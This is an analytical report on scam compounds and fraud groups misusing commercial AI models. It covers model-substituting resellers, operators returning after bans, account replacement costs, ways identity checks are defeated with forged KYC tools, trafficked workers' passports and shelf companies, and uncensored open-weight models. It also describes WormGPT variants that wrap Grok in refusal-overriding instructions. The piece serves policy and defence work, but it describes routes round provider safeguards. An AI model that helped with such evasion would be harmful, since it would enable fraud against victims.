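Some access is free. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that let other software use the free access that AI companies offer in their apps. The projects drew on 64 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. About a fifth of the connections they traced could choose or rotate among several accounts, which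 lets a user exceed the free allowance of any one account.

People created 93% of these projects in 2026. This figure probably overstates the growth, because older projects may have disappeared before the researchers searched. The researchers did not look at who used the projects, so the study shows that free access is easy to find, but not that fraud groups rely on it.

### What resellers deliver

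A group that buys from a reseller may not get the model it ordered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code published with academic papers and found 17 unofficial sellers of model access, which 187 papers had used. It then compared eight models from each of three popular sellers with the same models bought officially.

To identify a model, the researchers sent it questions that different models tend to answer differently, then compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 comparisons (46%), the closest match was not the model the seller had advertised. At two of the three sellers, for example, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on services whose models they knew, it raised a false alarm in 3% of tests on honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.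 Errors of that size would not explain 11 mismatches.

In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers resembled a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered. All three sellers appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash when customers ordered it, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% when bought from Google. The researchers suspect that the sellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

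Later in 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 sellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 (*What the Middleman Delivers*). Seven of the ten cheap sellers, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's. Through the worst seller, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the test questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official service.

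The difference between cheap and expensive sellers could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and quality, but they could easily have missed one because they had only three sellers. A buyer who pays more may therefore get a better model, but isn't guaranteed one.

A successful trial purchase is also a weak guarantee of later service. When Wu and colleagues repeated 35 of their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven results changed, although some of those changes may have been noise. Billing was also unreliable. For identical requests, five sellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than the official service did. The researchers could check account balances at one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens. If a seller added 4,200 tokens to a 100-token message, the customer would pay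 for 43 times as much input.

These problems would affect some fraud groups more than others. A compound that mainly translates short messages could probably manage with a small substitute model, though its wording might suffer. A business like the dating-app studio, whose software sends more than a million messages a week, would have more trouble if its supplier changed models without notice. Neither study tested fraud groups' own suppliers. The buyers in the first were researchers, and the second excluded sellers that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English website. Compounds may well use such sellers.

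Resellers can also disappear or steal from their customers. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues found, four had closed before the paper was finished, and 15 were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, secretly passed requests to a different model and installed software that stole customers' login details. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers, so a fraud group that sends its victim lists through one does not know who else will read them.

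### How quickly banned users return

The clearest published case of an operator returning after a ban involves the platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The ban did not cut off the platform's customers either, because the scientists could still reach Claude through companies with zero-data-retention contracts.

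Operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's models. They had prepared for a ban and had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, they "quickly" moved their traffic to the second, though Anthropic did not say how long this took. At its peak, the campaign made almost 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

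Two other cases show how long stolen access can last. An attacker suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking organisations with a stolen key that belonged to a company already broken into. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. Anthropic did not say who eventually cut off the access.

None of these users ran a scam compound, although one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate was also developing a shop for stolen payment cards. They may be better equipped to return than most fraud groups, because Alibaba has far more money and engineers and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates already specialised in stealing credentials. A compound can partly make up for lacking these advantages by paying a supplier for accounts. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests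 from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the networks that provide such accounts serve several customers at once.

The cases can't provide an average return time, because a provider learns of a return only if it recognises the user. The record omits groups that gave up and groups that came back unnoticed.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that scammers, especially those in large scam centres, very often respond to disruption by trying to restart and changing some of their behaviour. This general remark is the closest thing to a follow-up on fraud groups. OpenAI gave no dates and did not say how many succeeded in restarting.

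One of its cases does show a fraud group carrying on after another company acted. WhatsApp banned the investment groups run by a Cambodian network, and the network's operators then began telling targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. An OpenAI investigator posing as a target received one of these messages. The network had lost its chat groups but still had its staff and at least some of its contacts. It also had to explain the ban to people it was trying to convince, which may have put some of them off. Losing ChatGPT would not create that problem, because targets would not know about it.

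Outsiders could do a better follow-up without a provider's records. Anthropic published the names of several of the studio's dating apps and the web addresses behind them. A researcher could have checked every day whether the apps still worked, how quickly the personas replied and whether their English had changed. If such checks began shortly before the next ban, they would show how long the interruption lasted and whether the replacement model was worse.

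### What replacement accounts cost

If a compound has 200 accounts, one for each worker, and each lasts 30 days on average before the provider bans it, the compound has to replace about 6.7 accounts a day (200 ÷ 30). At $20 each, that costs $133 a day, or 67 cents per worker. The $20 is an assumption, because Zhang and colleagues compare some resellers' rates with official rates but give no price for a ready-made account.

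The daily cost is the number of accounts multiplied by the price and divided by the average lifetime. It rises if the provider finds accounts sooner or makes them harder to obtain:

| Average life of an account | $5 per account | $20 per account | $100 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $33 a day | $133 a day | $667 a day |
| 7 days | $143 a day | $571 a day | $2,857 a day |
| 1 day | $1,000 a day | $4,000 a day | $20,000 a day |

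Suppose the compound takes $10,000 a day from victims and would take $8,000 without AI. Replacing accounts at $133 a day costs less than 7% of the $2,000 that AI adds. The compound would make more money without AI only if replacing accounts cost more than $2,000 a day, which happens in three of the nine combinations. In all three, accounts last a week or less and cost more than $5 each.

The table may overstate the cost, since workers can share accounts or use free access. But it leaves out the time workers lose when an account closes. If one worker lost half a day to each ban, and that worker's share of the daily gain from AI were $10, the lost time would add $5 to the $20 price.

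Lost time matters much more if the provider closes all 200 accounts on the same day. If the compound takes two days to replace them, it loses $4,000 in takings and pays another $4,000 for the new accounts. The $8,000 total equals 60 days of ordinary account turnover at $133 a day. A compound with 200 spare accounts, like Alibaba with its second pool, could avoid the interruption and spend only the $4,000 needed to restock. To prevent that, the provider would have to find the spares before closing the accounts.

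### Bans by several companies at once

The example is a reason to find a group's whole set of accounts before closing any of them. Anthropic takes this approach with networks that copy its models, trying to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually. With fraud, however, the group continues to take money from victims while investigators map its accounts. A provider that can see someone is about to send the group their savings may do more good by acting immediately, even if the group returns the next day.

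If several companies banned a group at the same time, the group could also find it harder to switch to another provider. Companies already share some of the information they would need to do this. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban, and the tip led Anthropic to someone using Claude to mass-produce political posts in Kenya. But it's unclear from the published reports of such exchanges whether the companies timed their bans to coincide.

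Much of what companies share also goes out of date. A group can change its internet addresses and web domains, and OpenAI saw Cambodian scammers tell ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people took as a sign of AI writing. A group's working habits are probably harder to change. After banning the Bangladeshi operator, Anthropic expected new accounts and built detection around the person's behaviour, such as asking for headlines and stories in batches of a fixed size.

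Acting against a reseller could affect many groups at once, since one network may supply dozens of customers. But when Anthropic and its partners took down the networks behind the life-science platform, the operator returned after only a few days.

Repeated disruption can still change what a group produces. Stop News, a Russian influence operation, used AI-generated images heavily until OpenAI and Meta exposed it in 2024. When OpenAI found the operation using ChatGPT again in 2025, it was requesting far fewer images. VIGINUM, a French government agency, saw the same decline in what the operation published. But by then the operators were using other companies' tools to make videos, so the exposure may have changed their methods without reducing their output.

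Providers can also try to make replacement accounts scarcer. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they fail. If such a check raised the price of an account from $20 to $100, the compound in the example would still find it worth paying if each account lasted 30 days.

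## Do identity checks on customers keep fraud groups out?

Identity checks probably keep few organised fraud groups out today. The main providers check only some of their customers, and the chat apps that scam compounds rely on for translation don't require an identity document from most people. Wider checks could make bans harder to get round, because a group would need a new person's identity as well as a new email address for each account. But evidence from phone cards and shell companies suggests that groups can often get identities cheaply.

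### Who has to show a passport

New customers of an AI company typically give an email address, sometimes a phone number, and a payment card if the service is paid. In April 2025 OpenAI added an identity check for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API. Singh reports in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the aim was to reduce unsafe use. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, OpenAI probably also wanted to block developers in hostile countries and tie each developer to one organisation.

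OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a customer to photograph an original, physical government ID from a supported country, and the customer may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital licences. It may also ask a business for its registration number and compare its details with official records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The earlier limit was one organisation every 90 days, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), so one willing person could have verified about four a year.

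OpenAI does not list the models that require verification, and customers who fail it keep the access they already had. In 2025, unverified organisations could use GPT-5 but could not stream its answers word by word. That restriction would have made little difference to a scam compound using the model for translation.

OpenAI asks ChatGPT users for identity documents mainly to establish age. Software estimates each user's age, and adults it mistakes for minors have to upload an ID and take a live selfie. Huxiu reports that OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult. This check does little against scammers. Only one of OpenAI's published fraud cases, Date Bait, involved an API customer.

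Anthropic can ask for documents on its consumer service too. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that the company was preparing to verify some users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks apply to "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic has not specified those uses. Keeping them secret makes the check harder to plan for, but it also means outsiders cannot judge how many fraud groups would face it.

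Google does not appear to have published comparable rules for Gemini customers. Most Gemini features require a Google account, but criminals register these accounts in bulk.

OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse service in some countries, including China. Scam workers commonly use a VPN to get round limits based on internet addresses. An identity check enforces regional limits better, because a VPN doesn't change the country on a passport. But a Chinese manager could have a worker from a supported country take the check.

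### Laws for model companies and laws for cloud hosts

A law that makes model companies identify their customers can affect only people who use those companies' services. A law that makes cloud hosts, which rent out computers, do the same could affect a group running an open-weight model on a rented machine. Neither law would affect a group running a model on its own computer, such as the gaming PC that runs Haotian AI's face-swapping software.

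China has had a law of the first kind since January 2023. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card number. Real-name registration may partly explain why compound managers feared surveillance through Chinese models. If so, the rules drove some fraud groups away from Chinese services, but those groups used ChatGPT instead.

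The United States appears to have no equivalent. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would develop guidance to help companies stop foreign rivals from copying their models through mass queries. The guidance might encourage stricter customer checks, but it would not be aimed at fraud.

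In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed stricter checks for American cloud hosts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require hosts to record every customer's name, address, payment source, email, phone number and IP addresses, and to verify the identities of foreign customers. For company customers, hosts would also have to identify anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make the same checks.

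The rule would apply to services that let customers run software they choose, so it would cover a compound that rented a server to run an open-weight model. It probably would not cover someone who only sends questions to a model the host has already installed. But the i2 Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition was vague enough to include almost any online service that lets users enter information.

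The proposal also has gaps that a fraud group could use. Hosts would not have to verify American customers, and the rule would not cover foreign hosts or American hosts' foreign subsidiaries. In an earlier consultation, some commenters predicted that malicious customers would be skilled enough to avoid the checks. The i2 Coalition found no substantial evidence in the proposal that it would work.

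The US Commerce Department's proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers has not taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, listed it as unfinished, based on a March 2025 copy. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as yet to come, though the company sells identity checks and has an interest in telling hosts to prepare. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

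A newer rule on hosts took effect on 19 November 2026, but it concerns export controls. Previously, those controls did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to its chips to customers in countries to which it could not have shipped them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 of them, and a scam compound would need only a tiny fraction of that to translate its messages.

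IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) covers another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let hosts report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This could help a host that had already noticed something wrong, but would not require hosts to find out who their customers are.

| Measure | Who must or may act | Status in late 2026 | Could it affect self-run models? |
|---|---|---|---|
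| Chinese deep-synthesis rules | Model companies serving users in China | In force since January 2023 | No |
| US cloud identification rule | American hosts and businesses reselling their services | Proposed in January 2024 | Yes, on computers rented from those hosts |
| US remote-access rule | Exporters of advanced chips and data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 | Only at a scale far beyond a compound's needs |
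| Cloud Security Act | Cloud hosts, voluntarily | Bill introduced in June 2026 | Yes, if a host becomes suspicious |

### Forged faces and real passports

An identity check usually compares a document with a face, and software can fake both. In October 2024 the security company Cato Networks described ProKYC, a tool sold to people who open fraudulent accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. In the seller's demonstration, the tool generated the face of a person who didn't exist, put it on a passport and animated it for the exchange's live facial check. A subscription cost $629 a year. The demonstration was an advertisement, so it doesn't show how often ProKYC succeeds or whether it would work against the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Haotian AI was selling a tool for getting through selfie checks in April 2026, which suggests that demand has continued.

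On the Dread forum, Sundriyal and colleagues found 2,121 posts in a community about fake IDs and 1,499 in one about forgeries, where users also discuss getting round KYC checks. Together they make up about 5% of the posts in the study. These forgers' customers probably try to fool banks and exchanges more often than AI companies, but the same documents could work on both.

A scam compound may be able to pass identity checks without forged documents, because compounds commonly confiscate their workers' passports and the workers are there to take the selfies. A compound with 200 workers therefore has up to 200 genuine identities, fewer if some workers come from countries the provider does not support. Each check would correctly identify the worker, who may be a victim of trafficking, but not the managers. Police who relied on that record could pursue the wrong person.

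The rule of one account per person makes these identities run out. In the earlier example, the compound has 200 accounts that each last 30 days, so it needs about 2,430 new ones a year. If the provider recognises a banned person who tries to verify again, the compound's own staff can supply only the first 200. If ten workers shared each account, the compound would need only about 243 a year, but ten people using one account at once would be easier to notice. The compound could also buy or forge identities. ProKYC's subscription, spread over 2,430 accounts, would add 26 cents to each, not counting labour or failed attempts.

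Stolen personal data is plentiful. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a single technology provider. A stolen name and number won't get anyone past a selfie check, but they would be more useful against a host that checked only names, addresses and phone numbers. The American cloud proposal would allow checks without identity documents if the host could reasonably believe the result.

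A fraud group can also present itself as a business by buying a shelf company, which is registered and then left inactive until a buyer wants a company with a history. Nemeroff (2026), in *The lights are on, but nobody’s home*, warns that shelf companies can pass predictable know-your-customer (KYC) checks because their registrations are real. Finding a company's owner has also become harder in the United States. In 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, made permanent a March 2025 change that exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. AI companies could not have searched those reports, but police investigating a suspicious customer will now have less information about who owns it.

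Fraud groups need none of this if someone else passes the check. Resellers can verify an account and sell access to it, and a stolen API key belongs to a customer who may already have been verified. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other credentials. A stricter check at sign-up would make it harder to get access without a stolen key, which might simply raise the price of stolen keys.

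### What SIM cards and shell companies suggest

No AI company appears to have published fraud figures from before and after it introduced identity checks. Phone companies and financial firms have checked customers for much longer, and their experience is mostly discouraging.

Mexico began registering mobile phone users in 2009 and repealed the law about three years later. According to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, recorded extortion calls per day rose by 40% between 2009 and 2010. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether registration contributed to the rise or whether extortion would have grown even faster without it. Operators also had a commercial reason to oppose the law. Still, those figures are hard to reconcile with a large reduction in phone crime. In a 2016 review of registration laws, the GSMA said it knew of no empirical evidence that they directly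 reduce crime.

Poor enforcement may explain part of this. The Philippines passed a SIM registration law in 2022, largely to stop text scams. The following year, investigators told the country's Senate that they had registered a SIM card using a picture of a monkey. An AI company that compares a live selfie with a passport should do better, so the failure of weak checks is only limited evidence that stricter checks would fail.

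There is some evidence that identity rules make fake accounts more expensive. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked what sellers charged to verify a fake online account by text message in the year to July 2025. The average was almost $5 in Japan and a little over $3 in Australia, where buyers of SIM cards must show identification. It was about 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, which have looser rules. Other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. A fraud group can also use numbers from the cheapest country an AI company accepts, so strict rules in Japan will not raise the group's costs if the company accepts British numbers.

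The best experiment is on shell companies. For *Global Shell Games*, published in 2012, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for customers. International standards call for such firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The experiment did not measure how much crime followed, but it shows that a determined buyer could easily have found a firm that didn't ask for identification.

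Banks face stricter supervision than AI companies, yet fraud groups still obtain bank accounts by recruiting mules, who pass the identity check under their own names. Bank checks do help investigators trace and freeze money. An AI company's checks would help less with this because the company holds no money for the victim to recover. Its records could still identify whoever opened the account, which is useful if that person is a manager or a vendor.

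AI companies could test their identity checks without publishing anything about individual customers. If OpenAI's rules make accounts scarcer, resellers should charge more for verified accounts than for unverified ones. Researchers who already buy from resellers could track that price difference. OpenAI could also compare how soon banned groups return to products that require verification and to products that don't.

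### Honest customers without the right papers

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. A universal passport check would exclude them as well as scammers, and many more people have only documents that a provider rejects. Even someone with valid papers can fail. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer's verification locked because of an apparent mismatch in the document's language. Staff said that the system did not allow a second attempt and that support could not reset it. OpenAI's current rules mention retries and appeals but do not guarantee them to everyone. A fraud group can try again with another person's passport, which an honest developer can't do.

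Identity checks also end anonymous use. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that people tell chatbots their most private thoughts, and that Illinois law gives special protection to biometric information. Someone asking about an illness or an abusive partner may reasonably not want a passport attached to the account. Even if the provider never connects the passport with the conversations, a court could order it to do so.

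Thieves can target the images collected in identity checks. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside company, holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but does not copy them or train models on them. TechRadar reported that some users were worried about storage anyway. Geudens (2026) argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory checks feed the crime they are meant to prevent, citing a November 2026 breach at a supplier to Belgian recycling centres that exposed the data of about 1.2 million people. That supplier did not run identity checks for an AI company, so the breach is not evidence about Persona's security. But stolen passport images with matching selfies would be more useful to a forger than a list of addresses.

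Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, doubts that checks would have caught a hacker who stole data on about 68,000 people from South Korean financial firms. He had used Claude Code. The security firm CrowdStrike traced him through files he had left open on the internet, so Avis is right that finding him did not require an identity register. A check might still have kept him off Claude, since CrowdStrike thinks he may live in Guangdong, where Anthropic does not offer its service. But he also used an open-source hacking tool, which no identity check would have kept from him.

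### Checking only some customers

Providers can reduce these costs by checking only customers who want risky capabilities or use a model heavily. Anthropic already checks organisations that want help with security work Claude would otherwise block. According to Avis, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, expanded in October 2026, has three tiers. Each applicant must verify its identity and let Anthropic retain its data, and the US government helps review applicants for the top tier.

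This approach is harder to apply to fraud, because translation and friendly conversation are not separate capabilities that a provider can restrict. Cloning a stranger's voice is easier to separate. A voice company could leave ordinary narration open to everyone and ask for identification only when a customer wants to copy a real person's voice, which would affect far fewer honest users than checking everyone.

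A volume limit would catch some businesses that a risk-based check would miss, such as the dating-app studio with its almost 170,000 messages a day. But customers can avoid the limit by spreading their traffic across accounts. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude, the average account carried fewer than 860 exchanges a day, so a threshold of 1,000 per account would have missed most of the accounts if the traffic was evenly spread. The studio could have stayed under the same threshold with about 170 accounts. If each worker in a compound had an account and sent 500 messages a day, each account would reach only half the threshold.

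Providers would therefore have to add up the traffic of connected accounts, identifying them by the payment details and internet addresses that investigators already compare. Once a group of accounts crossed the threshold, the provider could ask who controlled them and what they were selling. If the customer was a vendor such as KT, whose translation software was used in compounds, or a business such as the dating-app studio, a reviewer could then install its product and read its advertisements. This would have exposed the studio's deception, which a passport check could not have done.

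## Can open-weight models replace what a ban takes away?

A group that keeps losing accounts, or can't pass an identity check, can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. Current open-weight models are probably good enough for translation and friendly conversation, which make up most of what scam compounds do with ChatGPT, and they cost very little to run. They are a weaker substitute for writing complicated software. Yet criminals still pay for stolen and resold access to closed models. Either the free substitutes have drawbacks that benchmarks don't show, or bans have seldom given groups a reason to switch.

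### How far behind open-weight models are

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first months of 2026. Edwards and Emberson work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into one index of general capability. In October 2025 Epoch had put the gap at three months. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten.

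A romance scammer barely uses the skills these tests measure. A model can ask a lonely man about his day in fluent English without being good at mathematics or programming, and once it does that well, getting better at mathematics adds little. *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about programming, which is that past a certain level an open-weight model is useful however far ahead the best closed models are.

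The WhatsApp trial by Gressel and colleagues gives a rough idea of that level for fraud, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model, was already good enough for it. According to the LessWrong discussion, a November 2025 evaluation found that Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, could handle software tasks of about the same length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. Programming ability is only a proxy for conversational ability, but open-weight models have had another year to improve since then.

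No one appears to have published a test comparing open-weight and closed models on a whole romance scam. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, is closer to the task than a hacking test. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* that open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones in the site's ratings since 2023 but have never taken a substantial lead. But the votes are mostly on short exchanges, and a romance scammer has to keep up a false identity for weeks.

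How much translation quality scammers lose by switching to an open-weight model probably depends on the language. Chinese and English are easy for any large model. The Wrong Number scammers also wrote in Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, for which developers have much less training text, so a weaker model is more likely to make mistakes that a native speaker would notice.

Open-weight models may be best prepared for holding a persona, because hobbyists have spent years adapting them for role-play. A group could also train one further on its own playbook. Small models are more likely to make mistakes, such as giving an invented widow two children in one message and none in a later one.

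Remembering a long conversation depends partly on the software around the model. If a romance scammer and a target exchange 60 messages a day of 25 tokens each, they produce 90,000 tokens in two months. Many open-weight models can read 128,000 tokens at once, so the whole conversation would fit. But rereading it before every reply would be slow and wasteful. The agent in the WhatsApp trial worked from daily summaries instead, and an open-weight model could write those too.

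Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle either. People on dating apps don't expect a stranger to answer within a second, so response time matters less than how many conversations a computer can handle at once. GTG-15001, the dating-app studio that Anthropic exposed, needed about two messages a second on average.

### What 2.36 million messages would cost

Anthropic counted 2.36 million messages from the studio's personas in two weeks. If the model read 1,500 tokens for each message, enough for the persona's instructions, a summary and the latest messages, and wrote 60, the total would be 3.54 billion input tokens and about 142 million output tokens. The prices below are assumptions, because Anthropic did not say which Claude model the studio used or what it paid its resellers.

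| Model | Assumed price | Cost for two weeks | Cost per person contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed model | $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output | $21,240 | 85 cents |
| Small closed model | $1 and $5 | $4,250 | 17 cents |
| Small open-weight model, run by a hosting company | $0.10 and $0.40 | $410 | Under 2 cents |
| Small open-weight model on two rented AI chips | $2.50 per chip per hour | $1,680 | 7 cents |

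It is realistic for the open-weight model to cost less in this example. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open-weight models AISI tested are much cheaper to run than the closed ones. Renting chips costs the studio more than paying a hosting company by the token, because it would pay for the chips even when few users were online. But if it rented chips, no company providing a model service would process its messages.

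If the open-weight model worked equally well, losing access to a small closed model would save the studio about $3,840 every two weeks. A small difference in quality could cancel that saving. If the studio took an average of $1 from each of its 25,000 users, it would lose money by switching if revenue fell by more than 15%. At $10 per user, a drop of more than 1.5% would be enough. In a romance-investment scam, one victim may send thousands of dollars, so the price of the model hardly matters and a group has good reason to pay for whichever model is slightly more persuasive.

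Cheap models also affect groups that nobody has banned. Compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for a model through an API. One person could plausibly send 500 messages in a day. At the table's prices, those messages would cost about 90 cents with the small closed model and 9 cents with the hosted open-weight one. Unless compounds need far longer prompts than this estimate assumes, most of the cost of automation is in building and supervising the system.

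### Thousands of uncensored models

A scammer who only needs translation can use an unmodified open-weight model. Such a model is more likely to refuse requests for threats or sexual blackmail, but a group could download an uncensored model for those. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to count such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them.

They considered it infeasible to install and test hundreds of thousands of models one by one, and many models' descriptions don't mention whether they refuse requests. So they gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 datasets used to train them, and built a graph linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. A model trained on a collection of harmful answers, for example, was probably uncensored even if its description didn't mention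 it.

The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, then used them to train software to classify the rest by their descriptions and their neighbours in the graph. On models with known labels, about 99% of the models it classified as uncensored were uncensored, and it found about 99% of the uncensored ones. It identified 11,598 uncensored models in total.

Lin and colleagues then sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of these uncensored models and to 22 that the software had classed as censored. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests and the censored models 23%. For requests about fraud and deception, the figures were 79% and 25%. "Uncensored" models therefore refuse less often, but some still refused about a third or more of the requests.

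The total of 11,598 overstates how much choice a criminal has. About three-quarters were copies of other models, compressed to run on cheaper hardware. The count also includes models that never had safety training. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads, many of which must have come from ordinary developers and researchers. Still, new uploads rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so anyone looking for an uncensored model has plenty to choose from.

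Developers' descriptions suggest that sex is a much bigger attraction than fraud. Lin and colleagues sorted the advertised functions into ten types, including explicit role-play (3,446 models) and offensive cybersecurity (413), and none of the ten was fraud. Of the 52 web applications they found running on uncensored models, 37 offered explicit role-play. The models could still be used for fraud, because one that can play a flirtatious stranger for a paying customer can also do so to deceive a victim.

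The researchers collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums, Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums, then filtered them for language-model terms and read those that remained. Only 32 listings concerned uncensored models, and together they named 61 uncensored models. Twenty of the listings promoted finished applications. In the others, experienced users recommended models or explained how to build a private alternative to commercial criminal chatbots. The advertised purposes were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

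The search relied on model names, so it would have missed anyone who wrote only that they ran "a local model". Staff in a scam compound also have little reason to advertise on a hacking forum. The 32 listings show that some criminals know how to use these models and teach others, but they are not evidence that fraud groups have adopted them.

### What WormGPT and its successors ran on

Some sellers offer criminals ready-made chatbots that supposedly have no restrictions. The best known, WormGPT, appeared on Hack Forums in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was small even then. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month. The operators closed it in August 2023, on the day a journalist named one of them.

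*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 malicious chatbot services from WormGPT's first year. Many were thin layers over OpenAI's models. Three stopped working in January 2024 when OpenAI retired the models they depended on, a routine product decision unrelated to enforcement. Buyers also risked getting nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access. Customers sent WormGPT's operators about $28,000 in under two months, and the last payment arrived five weeks after the service had closed.

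Later sellers reused the WormGPT name. Simonovich got two newer WormGPTs to reveal their instructions and technical details. One, advertised in February 2025, sent requests to xAI's closed model, Grok, with instructions meant to override its refusals. The other was based on Mistral's open-weight model, Mixtral, and had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members.

Xanthorox's seller advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI that protected customers' privacy. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several companies' commercial products, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts involved. Google concluded that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones instead.

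A customer who buys one of these products to escape provider-side safeguards may therefore still be subject to them. Google could stop all of Xanthorox's Gemini traffic by closing the seller's accounts, though the seller could move to another supplier. No model provider could cut off the Mixtral version this way, because its seller could run the model on any rented server. Sellers aimed these products mainly at hackers, and none of the compound workers whose tools the Associated Press and C4ADS examined appears to have needed one.

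### Why groups still use ChatGPT and Claude

Sellers on criminal forums offer API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to Sophos' *AI in the underground*. In May 2026 Google described professional services that automate account registration to give customers anonymous, premium access to closed models. By September, average underground prices for accounts on Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had more than doubled since the start of the year, SecurityBrief reported. Buyers paid these higher prices even though they could download open-weight models for free.

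The price rise is weaker evidence about fraud than it appears. It includes prices for coding tools such as Cursor and Devin, and people who write software have more to gain from the best models than people who write romance-scam messages. Prices could also have risen because providers were closing accounts faster, making them scarcer.

Convenience probably explains much of why compounds use ChatGPT rather than open-weight models. A worker can open ChatGPT in a browser, whereas a local model needs a suitable computer and someone to install and maintain it. For a large compound, this is a modest one-off cost. Software written for one language model often needs only small changes to use another, so a vendor such as KT, whose translation tool compounds already used, could switch models once for all its customers, and the workers might not notice.

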